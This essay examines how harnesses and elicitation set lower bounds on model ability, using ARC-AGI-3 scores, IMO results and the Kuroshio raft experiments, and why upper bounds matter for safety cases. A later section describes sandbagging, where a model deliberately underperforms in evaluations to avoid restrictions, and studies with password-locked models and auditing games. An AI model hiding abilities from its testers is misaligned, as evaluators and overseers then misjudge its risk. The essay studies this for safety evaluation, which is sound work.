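The choice of harness can change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2 per cent, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's list, which evidently gives each model's better result, Fable 5.2 has 97.72 per cent and GPT-6.2 has 100. The second comparison is probably not useful for choosing between the two models for long jobs, because both scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish them.

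GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that scores in the Standard harness depended partly on how much of the model's thinking the harness kept. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. In the Standard harness it scored 17.5 per cent at low effort but 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off. The most likely explanation is that, with no private reasoning, the model did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level, including with reasoning off. With reasoning off, the adapter had no private reasoning to preserve, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must account for most of the 61-point gain.

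The 99.9 per cent run, which had better memory, also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7 per cent run. Astra used about half as much text with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved in both harnesses.

### How much belongs to the harness's authors

Nvidia's headline summary credits its research project, AVO, with taking Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". Nvidia correctly warns in the body of the article that the two figures do not measure AVO's contribution. It used a different reasoning setting from ARC Prize, whose *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time for only one setting. Nvidia also used the public games, whereas the 30 per cent score came from the semi-private set. Nobody has reported Opus 5's score on the public set in the Standard harness, but it is probably above 30 per cent, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly twice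 as high there as on the semi-private set.

Even a perfectly matched pair of scores would not show how much of the result is due to the harness and how much to the model. The Duke harness added 97 points to Opus 4.6's score on one game and nothing on another, so neither the harness nor the model was worth a fixed number of points. It is more useful to ask what the harness contains. If it contains knowledge of particular games, the score is worthless as evidence about the model. (The replay harness needs no model at all.) At the other extreme, a harness might only give the model a place to keep notes, which would help with almost any long task and takes little away from the model's achievement.

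Many harnesses fall between these extremes. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares a general agent with one made for ARC-AGI-3, to find out why the specialised agent can do better even when both have the same information about the games. The specialised harness differs mainly in that it sorts observations by level and attempt and controls when the model restarts a level. Both are sensible ways to play a game with levels. The model might have thought of them itself, but the programmers had already built them into the harness.

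Most of the gain from a harness seems to come from general facilities, such as a searchable log and a place to run code. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a minimal harness that logs everything the model has seen and done and lets it search the log with code. The harness came within two to four points of the best earlier ones while using less than a quarter as many tokens, and Faisal reports that an approach of this kind won the competition's prize for papers. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the model used the place to run code to write its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize still treats the result as the joint performance of model and tools, because its human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad.

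Harness designers' contribution to the scores has probably shrunk as models have improved. In March, Opus 4.6 made no progress on TR87 until it had the Duke researchers' harness. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on games that ARC Prize had kept private, using only its maker's general settings.

### One graphics card for nine hours

A harness's score on the public set is weak evidence of how it will do on new games, because its developers can practise on those 25 games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several harnesses with 99 or 100 per cent there, at costs from $400 to nearly $3,000. The annual competition on the website Kaggle is a harder test. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), each entry runs on a single graphics processor with no network connection and has nine hours to play all the games, none of which the entrants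 have seen. If an entry plays all 55 games in the competition set, it has an average of under ten minutes for each, compared with a median of 7.4 minutes for human attempts.

These rules exclude the large commercial models, which run only on their makers' computers. Entrants have to use models with downloadable weights that are small enough to run on one card. ARC Prize (2026) describes the three entries that led at the end of June. The winner, the Duck, used a model with 27 billion weights that played by writing and running short programs. The company that built it, Tufa Labs, found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse. The third-placed entrant found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones.

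Scores then rose quickly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports a score of 16.53 for its own entry, or 13.7 times the June winner's score. That implies the Duck scored only about 1.2. By early December, Frieder (2026) reported 75.56 in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. Frieder used an open model from the Qwen family with 176 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, it would need about 350 gigabytes of memory, several times what the card holds, so Frieder removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at three bits per weight. The agents test their guesses about a game in short bursts of actions. They record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, which survive when the model's context fills up. This is another fix for the memory loss that had held back GPT-5.6 Sol.

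Frieder's figure is the best of several submissions on a leaderboard that entrants could watch during the contest, so luck may have raised it a little, as it does whenever a tester picks the best of many harnesses. Faisal gives 72.56 per cent as the winning score in the final results, again from Tufa Labs. Either way, one card and nine hours are enough to score more than 70 per cent on unfamiliar games of this type. This sets a far tighter upper bound on the means required than the commercial models do, since nobody outside the companies knows how much hardware those models run on.

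However, the hardware limit applies only while the system is playing. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen model with far more computing power, and Frieder trained some versions further for the contest. The entrants also spent months designing systems for this benchmark. They showed that such a system can run on one card, but not that someone with only one card could have produced it.

The compressed Qwen model's score of 75.56 also doesn't show that it is more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent. The games were different, and Astra's harness gave it no code, no files and no help from people who knew the format.

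### Gemini 2.5 Pro at the Mathematical Olympiad

The same thing had happened with mathematics in July 2025, without games or tools. MathArena, a project that tests models on newly set competition problems, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It used the ordinary commercial model, not the Deep Think version that reached the gold-medal standard. For each answer, the model wrote 32 solutions, compared them in pairs and submitted the one it judged best. Human graders gave it about 13 of the 42 points (31.6 per cent), below the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

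Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then ran the same model on the same problems and solved five of the six, as they report in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (2025). In their procedure, the model writes a solution and tries to improve it. A second prompt tells the model to act as a strict examiner and list every error and gap. The model corrects the solution using that list, and the cycle repeats. Huang and Yang accepted a solution only after it had passed the examination five times in a row.

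MathArena had already allowed 32 solutions per answer, so the low score did not come from a lack of attempts. Selecting the best solution doesn't help if all 32 are flawed, but Huang and Yang's procedure let the model try to repair a flawed proof. The first version of their work also suggested a general method, such as induction, for two of the problems, and that help counts among the permitted means. The procedure was not tuned to one model, as GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 later also solved five of the six problems with it, compared with scores of 38.1 and 21.4 per cent under MathArena's method.

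The 31.6 per cent score remains a sound lower bound on what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do with those problems. A reader who concluded from it that the model could not reach a bronze medal would have been proved wrong within about a week.

### How a lower bound lapses

A success stays a fact. GPT-6 Astra did score 99.9 per cent in September 2026, and no later harness can change that. But people usually want a lower bound to tell them what somebody could do now, and it can stop doing so in several ways:

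- **The model changes or disappears.** Once a developer has altered or retired a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the result. Sometimes customers never had the arrangement at all. TNW reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on a hacking benchmark from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, and that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. It is a bound on what OpenAI can do with Sol, not on what its customers can.
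- **The provider withdraws a tool.** The Provider Adapter relies on OpenAI's own services to store Astra's private reasoning, which outsiders can't read, and to summarise long conversations. If OpenAI switched those services off, other people would have to build a substitute, and until they did, they could count only on the 62.7 per cent from the Standard harness.
- **The harness fits only the old task.** A harness that sorts observations by level is no help with work that has no levels. Its score still holds for the games it played, but it can't support a projection to anything else.
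- **The testers change the scoring.** In March, according to The Decoder, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of ten human players and gave no bonus for beating them. The technical report of April uses a more typical player and allows a bonus. Opus 4.6's score is 0.25 per cent in the first account and 0.50 in the second, while GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26 to 0.20.

The scores of the winning competition entries should stay reproducible longest of all the ARC-AGI-3 scores. ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code, other people already have copies of the weights, and the systems run without a company's servers. Anyone who doubts a result can rerun it as long as somebody keeps the files, the games and a suitable graphics card.

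## What failed attempts show, and why upper bounds are harder

People can repeat a success to convince doubters, but a failure is harder to check because the next person to try may be more skilled. One nineteenth-century experimenter took 50 minutes to scrape through an adult skull and concluded that no adult could have survived the operation. Healed skulls show that this conclusion was wrong. The experimenter had assumed that a prehistoric surgeon would need at least as long as a beginner, and the experiment could not test survival because it involved skulls and no patients.

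Coles describes a similar failure in cooking. Scottish troops who retreated in 1327 reportedly left behind more than 400 hide cauldrons full of meat and water. Michael Ryder tried the method with a gallon of water in a five-pound sheepskin over an open fire. The skin shrank, and the water never boiled; most of it escaped or evaporated. Coles suggested trying again with a larger skin, or dropping hot stones into the water, rather than concluding that the troops had cooked some other way. The stones would probably have worked, because an archaeologist in Ireland had used them to boil water in a 100-gallon trough in half an hour.

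Yet Coles also thought that experiments were better at ruling things out than at proving them. His example was a beaten bronze shield, which tests had shown to be useless against Bronze Age weapons. This conclusion is safer than the one about skulls, because if a blade goes through the metal, the skill of the person holding the shield makes little difference. But it depends on how closely the copy matched the original, since thicker or harder metal might have stopped the blade.

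### Reed and bamboo rafts in the Kuroshio

A Japanese and Taiwanese team led by the anthropologist Yousuke Kaifu ran what is probably the most informative series of failures in experimental archaeology. People reached the Ryukyu Islands, between Taiwan and the main islands of Japan, about 35,000 to 30,000 years ago. Yonaguni, the nearest of them to Taiwan, was then about 105 kilometres away. The Kuroshio, one of the world's strongest ocean currents, flows north between the two. No boat from that time survives anywhere.

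The team chose three candidates that people could have built from local materials with the tools of the time: a reed raft, a bamboo raft and a dugout canoe. Since nobody knows what the real boats looked like, the team aimed to find the maximum performance of each type (Kaifu 2022, *A synthetic model of Palaeolithic seafaring in the Ryukyu Islands*). This was more ambitious than Heyerdahl's aim with the Kon-Tiki, which required only that one raft arrive.

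In July 2016, after trying several designs, the team launched two reed rafts from Yonaguni towards Iriomote, an island about 75 kilometres to the east. Each raft was about six metres long and had seven paddlers. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the crews arrived the next morning, but that a strong swell had interrupted the voyage overnight and an escort ship had briefly towed the rafts. Kaifu counted this as a failure. The rafts had drifted with a current of about one metre per second, and the reeds gradually soaked up water.

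*Palaeolithic seafaring in East Asia* (Kaifu, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes the bamboo rafts. A craftsman from the Amis, an indigenous people of Taiwan who traditionally fished from such rafts, built the first from eleven thick stems. Five professional or semi-professional sea kayakers paddled it from the Taiwanese coast on 11 June 2017, aiming for Green Island, in the middle of the Kuroshio current. In calm water it cruised at 0.83 metres per second. Where the current reached about 1.5 metres per second, the crew gradually lost control and could not get any further east. They gave up after 14 hours and 80 kilometres, ten kilometres short of the island.

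Earlier experimenters could only guess how much a current had affected a voyage. Kaifu and colleagues compared the raft's satellite track with a computer model that reconstructs the currents hour by hour, to work out how the raft had moved relative to the water. In the strongest part of the current, the raft travelled at only 14 degrees to the flow.

That angle shows that low speed was not the whole problem. A boat can cross a current even if it is slower than the current. If a crew paddles straight across a current of 1.5 metres per second at 0.83 metres per second, the boat should travel at about 29 degrees to the flow and reach the other side far downstream. The raft's progress across the current was less than half that paddling speed. Kaifu and colleagues mention a strengthening headwind from the south and cracks in the bamboo that let in water, and the paddlers were presumably tired.

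A better raft might have avoided some of this, so the team built another in 2018. It had seven stems in the flat Amis style, and its crew had larger paddles. It barely supported five people and moved at only 0.79 metres per second in calm water.

The failures are more convincing because the team gave the rafts several advantages. It used the best bamboo available in Taiwan, a species that may not have grown there in the colder climate of the time. The builders also switched to metal tools once they had confirmed that stone tools worked for nearly every stage. The exception was peeling the stems, which the Amis do to prevent cracks, so the team left the skin on. A technique that nobody has yet rediscovered might therefore have prevented some of the cracking.

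The team also ruled out sails, because the oldest known picture of one, from Egypt, is only about 5,000 years old. But in another experiment, a bamboo raft with a simple sail drifted more than 800 kilometres from Timor to Australia. If people had sails 35,000 years ago, we could learn little about how they reached the Ryukyus from the failures of paddled rafts.

### The dugout canoe

For the third candidate, the team used replicas of stone axes from Japan of about 38,000 years ago to fell a cedar one metre thick, which they hollowed into a canoe 7.5 metres long. Four men and a woman left Wushibi, on Taiwan's east coast, on 7 July 2019. Japan's National Museum of Nature and Science records that they reached Yonaguni after 225 kilometres and 45 hours 10 minutes. The full results appeared in 2025.

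Kaifu gives the canoe's cruising speed as about 1.08 metres per second, 30 per cent faster than the first bamboo raft. In the New York Times, Franz Lidz (2025) reports that the team calculated a boat needed at least two knots (1.03 metres per second) to cross the Kuroshio. The canoe exceeded that by only 5 per cent.

The crew waited two weeks for calm water, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Used Prehistoric Tools to Build a Canoe*. They had no compass, map, watch or satellite navigation, but they did have modern help. ExplorersWeb's *Reenactment of Ancient Canoe Voyage Shows How First Settlers Reached Japan* (2025) describes what happened at sea. A motorised ship escorted them and brought more water when theirs ran out, and fresh food when the heat spoiled what they had. One paddler mistook the glow of Japanese cities for the dawn, and the canoe went off course until the captain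 woke up. They first located Yonaguni by its lighthouse and saw the island itself after sunrise.

They were also lucky that the swell carried the canoe in the right direction while they rested on the second night. A Palaeolithic crew without a lighthouse might have found the island a few hours later, or missed it.

To find out how much luck mattered, the team used data from the voyage to simulate hundreds of others, varying the starting point, season and paddling strategy, in both the modern ocean and a reconstruction of the ancient one. ExplorersWeb reports that the simulated canoes got across even when the current was strongest, as long as they were paddled in the right direction. The University of Tokyo's *Ancient canoe replica tests Paleolithic migration theory* (2025) adds that crossings were more likely to succeed from northern Taiwan than from further south, and that aiming slightly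 south-east to offset the current worked best.

The simulations are good evidence that the crossing did not depend on that week's particular current. They are weaker evidence about the crew, because their paddling data come from five experienced people with an escort ship, and they don't account for paddlers running out of water or hallucinating, as some of the real ones did on the second evening.

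*Palaeolithic voyage for invisible islands beyond the horizon* (Kaifu, Kuo and colleagues, 2020) examined whether people could have drifted to the islands by accident, using the paths of 138 satellite-tracked buoys that had passed near Taiwan or the northern Philippines. The Kuroshio carried 127 of them north, and only six of those crossed to its eastern side, during storms, strong winter winds or disturbances in the current. This is strong evidence against accidental drift, because an unsteered boat, like a buoy, goes where wind and current take it, and the buoys covered many seasons between 1989 and 2017.

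Kaifu concludes that the first islanders probably used dugouts. Peter Bellwood, an archaeologist who was not involved, told Lidz that the team had found "the most likely answer". But the argument works by elimination, so it depends on the other craft having failed. Heyerdahl knew that ancient Peruvians had balsa rafts, whereas the oldest known dugouts in East Asia are only about 10,000 years old, and nobody has found the right kind of axe from the time of the migration in Taiwan or the Ryukyus. The team did not test bark or hide boats, for which it lacked suitable materials and local evidence. Kaifu told Scientific American that he would love other researchers to try other craft.

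### When a failure counts

A failed attempt shows that one procedure did not work on one occasion. To show that a feat was impossible, researchers need a reason to think that every other procedure would have failed too, including those nobody has tried. Measuring what caused the failure can provide that reason. If a paddled bamboo raft is always too slow and too heavy, changing the crew, route or season will not help much. To check that the cause is hard to avoid, researchers then have to let competent people change the design and see whether they fail for the same reason.

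A failure counts as evidence against feasibility when a measured mechanism explains it and competent variations fail too. The bamboo rafts largely meet both conditions. Ryder's sheepskin meets only the first, because he saw why the water was lost but did not try the obvious remedies. The skull experiment meets neither, because no one measured a limit on speed or had a second, more skilful surgeon try.

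Giving the performers more help also makes a success less informative and a failure more informative. Kaifu's metal tools would have slightly weakened the evidence from a successful raft voyage, but they strengthen the evidence from an unsuccessful one. A tester who wants to learn something from either outcome will therefore find it difficult to decide beforehand how much help to allow.

### No successes in twenty attempts

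AI testers can at least put a number on their failures. Suppose a model tries to break into a practice server twenty times and never succeeds. The 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is the rate p at which twenty failures in a row would have a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 14 per cent

For larger numbers of attempts, the limit is roughly three divided by that number. To get the limit below 1 per cent, the tester needs 299 failures and no successes, and to get it below one in a thousand, nearly 3,000.

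Those numbers matter because attackers can keep trying. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent would fail all twenty attempts 82 per cent of the time. An attacker who used it 100 times would still have a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

The limit also applies only to the harness that the tester used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether models can exploit a common type of software flaw. In the original harness, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the flaws. In a new harness from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. More runs in the original harness would have made the 5 per cent estimate more precise without showing that the model could do better.

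To apply the archaeological rule, testers must find out why the attempts failed. Suppose the records show that in fifteen of the twenty attempts, the harness cut off a long list of files before the one the model needed. Those failures have a clear mechanism, but it is in the harness, and anyone could fix it in an afternoon. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 had a similar cause. If the model saw every file, understood what each one did and still chose the wrong approach every time, the failures would be better evidence about the model. The testers should then change the prompt, the tools and the number of steps to see whether the model still makes the same mistake.

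Some failures have a cause that no harness can overcome. If a random 20-digit number is the only way to open a file, and the model has no information about the number, 100 guesses give it at most a 100 in 10²⁰ chance of success. The tester can establish this upper bound without running the model. But real computer systems nearly always have other ways in. For most tasks, nobody can yet measure a property of a language model that limits its performance the way the raft's speed and weight limited the paddlers.

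### Why safety decisions need upper bounds

A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know that users cannot do serious harm with it. If testers find that the model can help someone build a weapon, that lower bound is enough to justify stopping the release. If they find nothing, the company still needs an upper bound before it can conclude that release is safe.

In a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart argue that current tests cannot provide an upper bound on what a model can do. Companies increasingly rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Many of these rest on the assumption that a model probably cannot do harm with a dangerous ability it did not show in tests. But testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. Further training or a better harness may reveal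 an ability they missed. A model may also be able to do several parts of a dangerous task and learn the rest from material a user puts in the prompt.

Barnett and Thiergart distinguish between two sources of danger. With misuse, testers need to worry only about what people can get the model to do. With a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, testers have to worry about everything the model can do, including things no human has thought of asking for. Barnett and Thiergart think that tests could in principle assess the danger from misuse, if the testers are better than the attackers at finding harmful uses, but they consider current tests extremely likely to miss some of these uses.

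Their pessimism is right about C, the best result anyone could get from a model, since nobody can try every procedure, but less clearly so about a particular release. A company does not need to know what the world's best engineers could achieve in ten years if the people it is worried about are much less skilled and it can switch the model off next month.

### Evaluators who stand in for attackers

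Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* develops this reply. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure for finding an upper bound on how much harm particular models could do in a particular setting. The testers choose a measure of harm and a practice task that resembles the dangerous one. They get the best performance they can from the models on the practice task and use it to estimate a limit for the dangerous task.

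The company hires a team of evaluators to stand in for the attackers, and the team must be at least as capable as the people it replaces. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists working alone, who are probably fewer and less skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either.

In symbols, let a be the best success rate the attackers could reach, and e the rate the evaluators reach. If the evaluators really are at least as good, then:

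a ≤ e ≤ C

So a single rate can be a lower bound on what the model can do and an upper bound on what weaker users will do with it. The testers don't need to find C, but they still have to estimate e from a limited number of attempts. After twenty failures and no successes, they can say only that e is probably below 14 per cent. They also have to account for how often attackers will try.

The same comparison explains why some archaeological failures are convincing. Kaifu used professional kayakers and an Amis craftsman as stand-ins for Palaeolithic sailors, and they were plausibly as capable as the people they replaced. The person with the flake of glass, by contrast, stood in for surgeons who had probably performed the operation many times. Archaeologists usually have a harder task than AI evaluators, because the people they replace had a lifetime of practice. AI evaluators can often give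 themselves an advantage, for example by using a version of the model that has had no safety training and does not refuse dangerous requests.

That advantage disappears if attackers can get the weights, because they can then retrain the model themselves. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a capable government could probably steal the weights, and that a company's evaluators may not be able to match that government's experts. Redwood Research acknowledges that no team of evaluators can match everyone who works on a publicly available model, but argues that lone attackers mostly read the same published research as the evaluators. That argument is reasonable for amateurs, but not for an organisation that develops better methods and keeps them secret.

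The argument therefore works best for unskilled users of a model that stays on its developer's servers. Barnett and Thiergart would probably accept much of this in principle, since they also say that success depends on evaluators outperforming attackers. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether companies do the work well enough. That depends on their staff, time and security, which outsiders can check only if the companies publish the details.

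### Models with hidden abilities

Stand-in evaluators are less help if the model deliberately performs below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this to avoid restrictions that would follow from a high score. Matching the attackers' skill would then not be enough, because the model would behave differently for the evaluators than for the attackers.

To study the problem, researchers deliberately hide abilities in models. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Other testers then try to recover the ability without the password. Because the builders know what the model can do, they can tell whether a negative result is wrong, much as the healed skulls revealed the error in the surgical experiment.

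*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares several methods for recovering hidden abilities from two kinds of model. One kind has an ordinary password lock, and the other also has a stronger lock that changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability of both kinds, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only further training recovered the ability behind the stronger lock. Combining methods seemed to help, and the paper recommends further training wherever testers can use it.

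A tester who had used only prompts would therefore have reached the right conclusion about the multiple-choice questions and a badly wrong one about the programming task. One method's failure is weak evidence that others would fail, which is a good reason to vary methods and not just prompts.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports even better results for training. One team built models that hid abilities, and another tried to expose them. Training on a single correct example of the same kind of task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But the second team struggled to tell which models were sandbagging. It classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five when it could also train them. A large improvement after training is a useful warning sign, but an honest model may also improve.

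It would be a mistake to treat these results as proof that training always works. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that an ability which developers lock on purpose may differ from one that a model hides for its own reasons. The tasks in such studies also have known answers, so testers can supply correct examples. As Barnett and Thiergart object, nobody can supply correct examples of an attack that no human has yet invented. (Researchers continue to look for other methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries to find and change the parts of a model responsible for the lock, without using the password.)

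Redwood Research describes another problem with having only a small set of dangerous tasks. Suppose testers have ten tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, which it considers especially important, and that task is in the test group, the training may not affect that behaviour. Training on that task would solve the problem, but might also teach the model a new ability. The test would then measure what the model can learn, which is relevant if attackers can train it but otherwise overstates the danger.

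When Redwood Research published this analysis, it thought models could not yet sandbag so selectively. Models have become much more capable since then, so evaluators can't rely on that judgement without new evidence.

### What the EU code requires

Some of these ideas have become part of regulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires companies that sign the Code to do the following when they evaluate a model:

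- Use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art.
- Minimise the risk of underestimating the model, and of the model deceiving its testers.
- Match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model.
- Match the way the company expects people to use it.

Its examples of suitable measures include further training and changes to the harness, the tools, the prompts and the amount of computing the model may use for an answer. A company that ran a model once in a plain harness and reported a low score would therefore struggle to show that it had complied.

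The requirement to match misusers resembles Redwood Research's principle of substitution, except that evaluators who only match the attackers have no advantage over them. An attacker could therefore do better through a bit of luck or one clever idea. To get a dependable upper bound, a company should aim to exceed the attackers' abilities or add a margin to its results.

A company also has to match expected use in its tests because most customers will use the model in the company's own products, and a test in a much poorer harness would underestimate what ordinary people can do with it. A test in the standard product could still underestimate what a criminal with a custom harness can do, so the company has to satisfy both requirements.

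"State of the art" is a moving standard, so a harness that met it in July may be out of date by September. A company that follows the best published methods can also miss an unpublished one. However, the wording makes it hard for a company to defend an old test by saying it was good enough when it was designed.

The Code has limited reach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show compliance in other ways, and that the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the corresponding obligations.

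### Safety margins and repeated tests

Even good evaluators can test a model only with the methods available at the time. Companies can allow for later improvements mainly by acting before a score reaches the dangerous level or by repeating the tests. METR (2025) includes both in a template for company safety policies that draws on the EU Code and sets points at which a company must test again.

Suppose a company decides that a model would be dangerous if it could complete 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the company would add safeguards once a model completed 30 per cent. That margin is enough if later harnesses raise the score by less than 20 points. It would have been too small for GPT-4 Turbo, whose score on its test rose from 5 to 71 per cent, or for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

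A margin therefore assumes that the company knows roughly how much elicitation could improve. Past improvements give some indication, but testers tend to hear about the large ones, and gains on puzzle games may predict gains on hacking poorly. A margin wide enough for the largest known jumps would require safeguards for models that can do almost none of the tasks. That may be reasonable where the possible harm is very great, but it would be hard to justify for every minor risk.

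Companies also use margins to prepare for the next model. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before dangerous ones, and treat the gap between the two as time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be smaller than expected, so a model could cross it between tests. There may also be no gap if one improvement produces both abilities at once. A new harness could do this without any change to the model, for example if a better memory let it both plan a long attack and carry it out.

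Repeated testing reduces the need to predict. Redwood Research suggests that evaluators should treat the model and its surroundings as fixed during each period, test under somewhat pessimistic conditions, and retest as harnesses and training methods improve. Each result needs to hold only until the next test, so a company that tests every month can use a smaller margin than one that tests once a year.

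Evaluators should probably retest when a large improvement appears, rather than on a fixed timetable. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that most new releases of a harness change little, so there is little reason to test after every one. A published method that triples scores on a similar task is a good reason to test at once. This approach assumes that evaluators hear about an improvement as soon as attackers do, and that attackers cannot do much harm before the new test is finished.

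It also assumes that the company can act on the result. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can restrict its use or withdraw it. If the company has published the weights, a new test may still reveal the danger, but nobody can take back the copies people have already downloaded.
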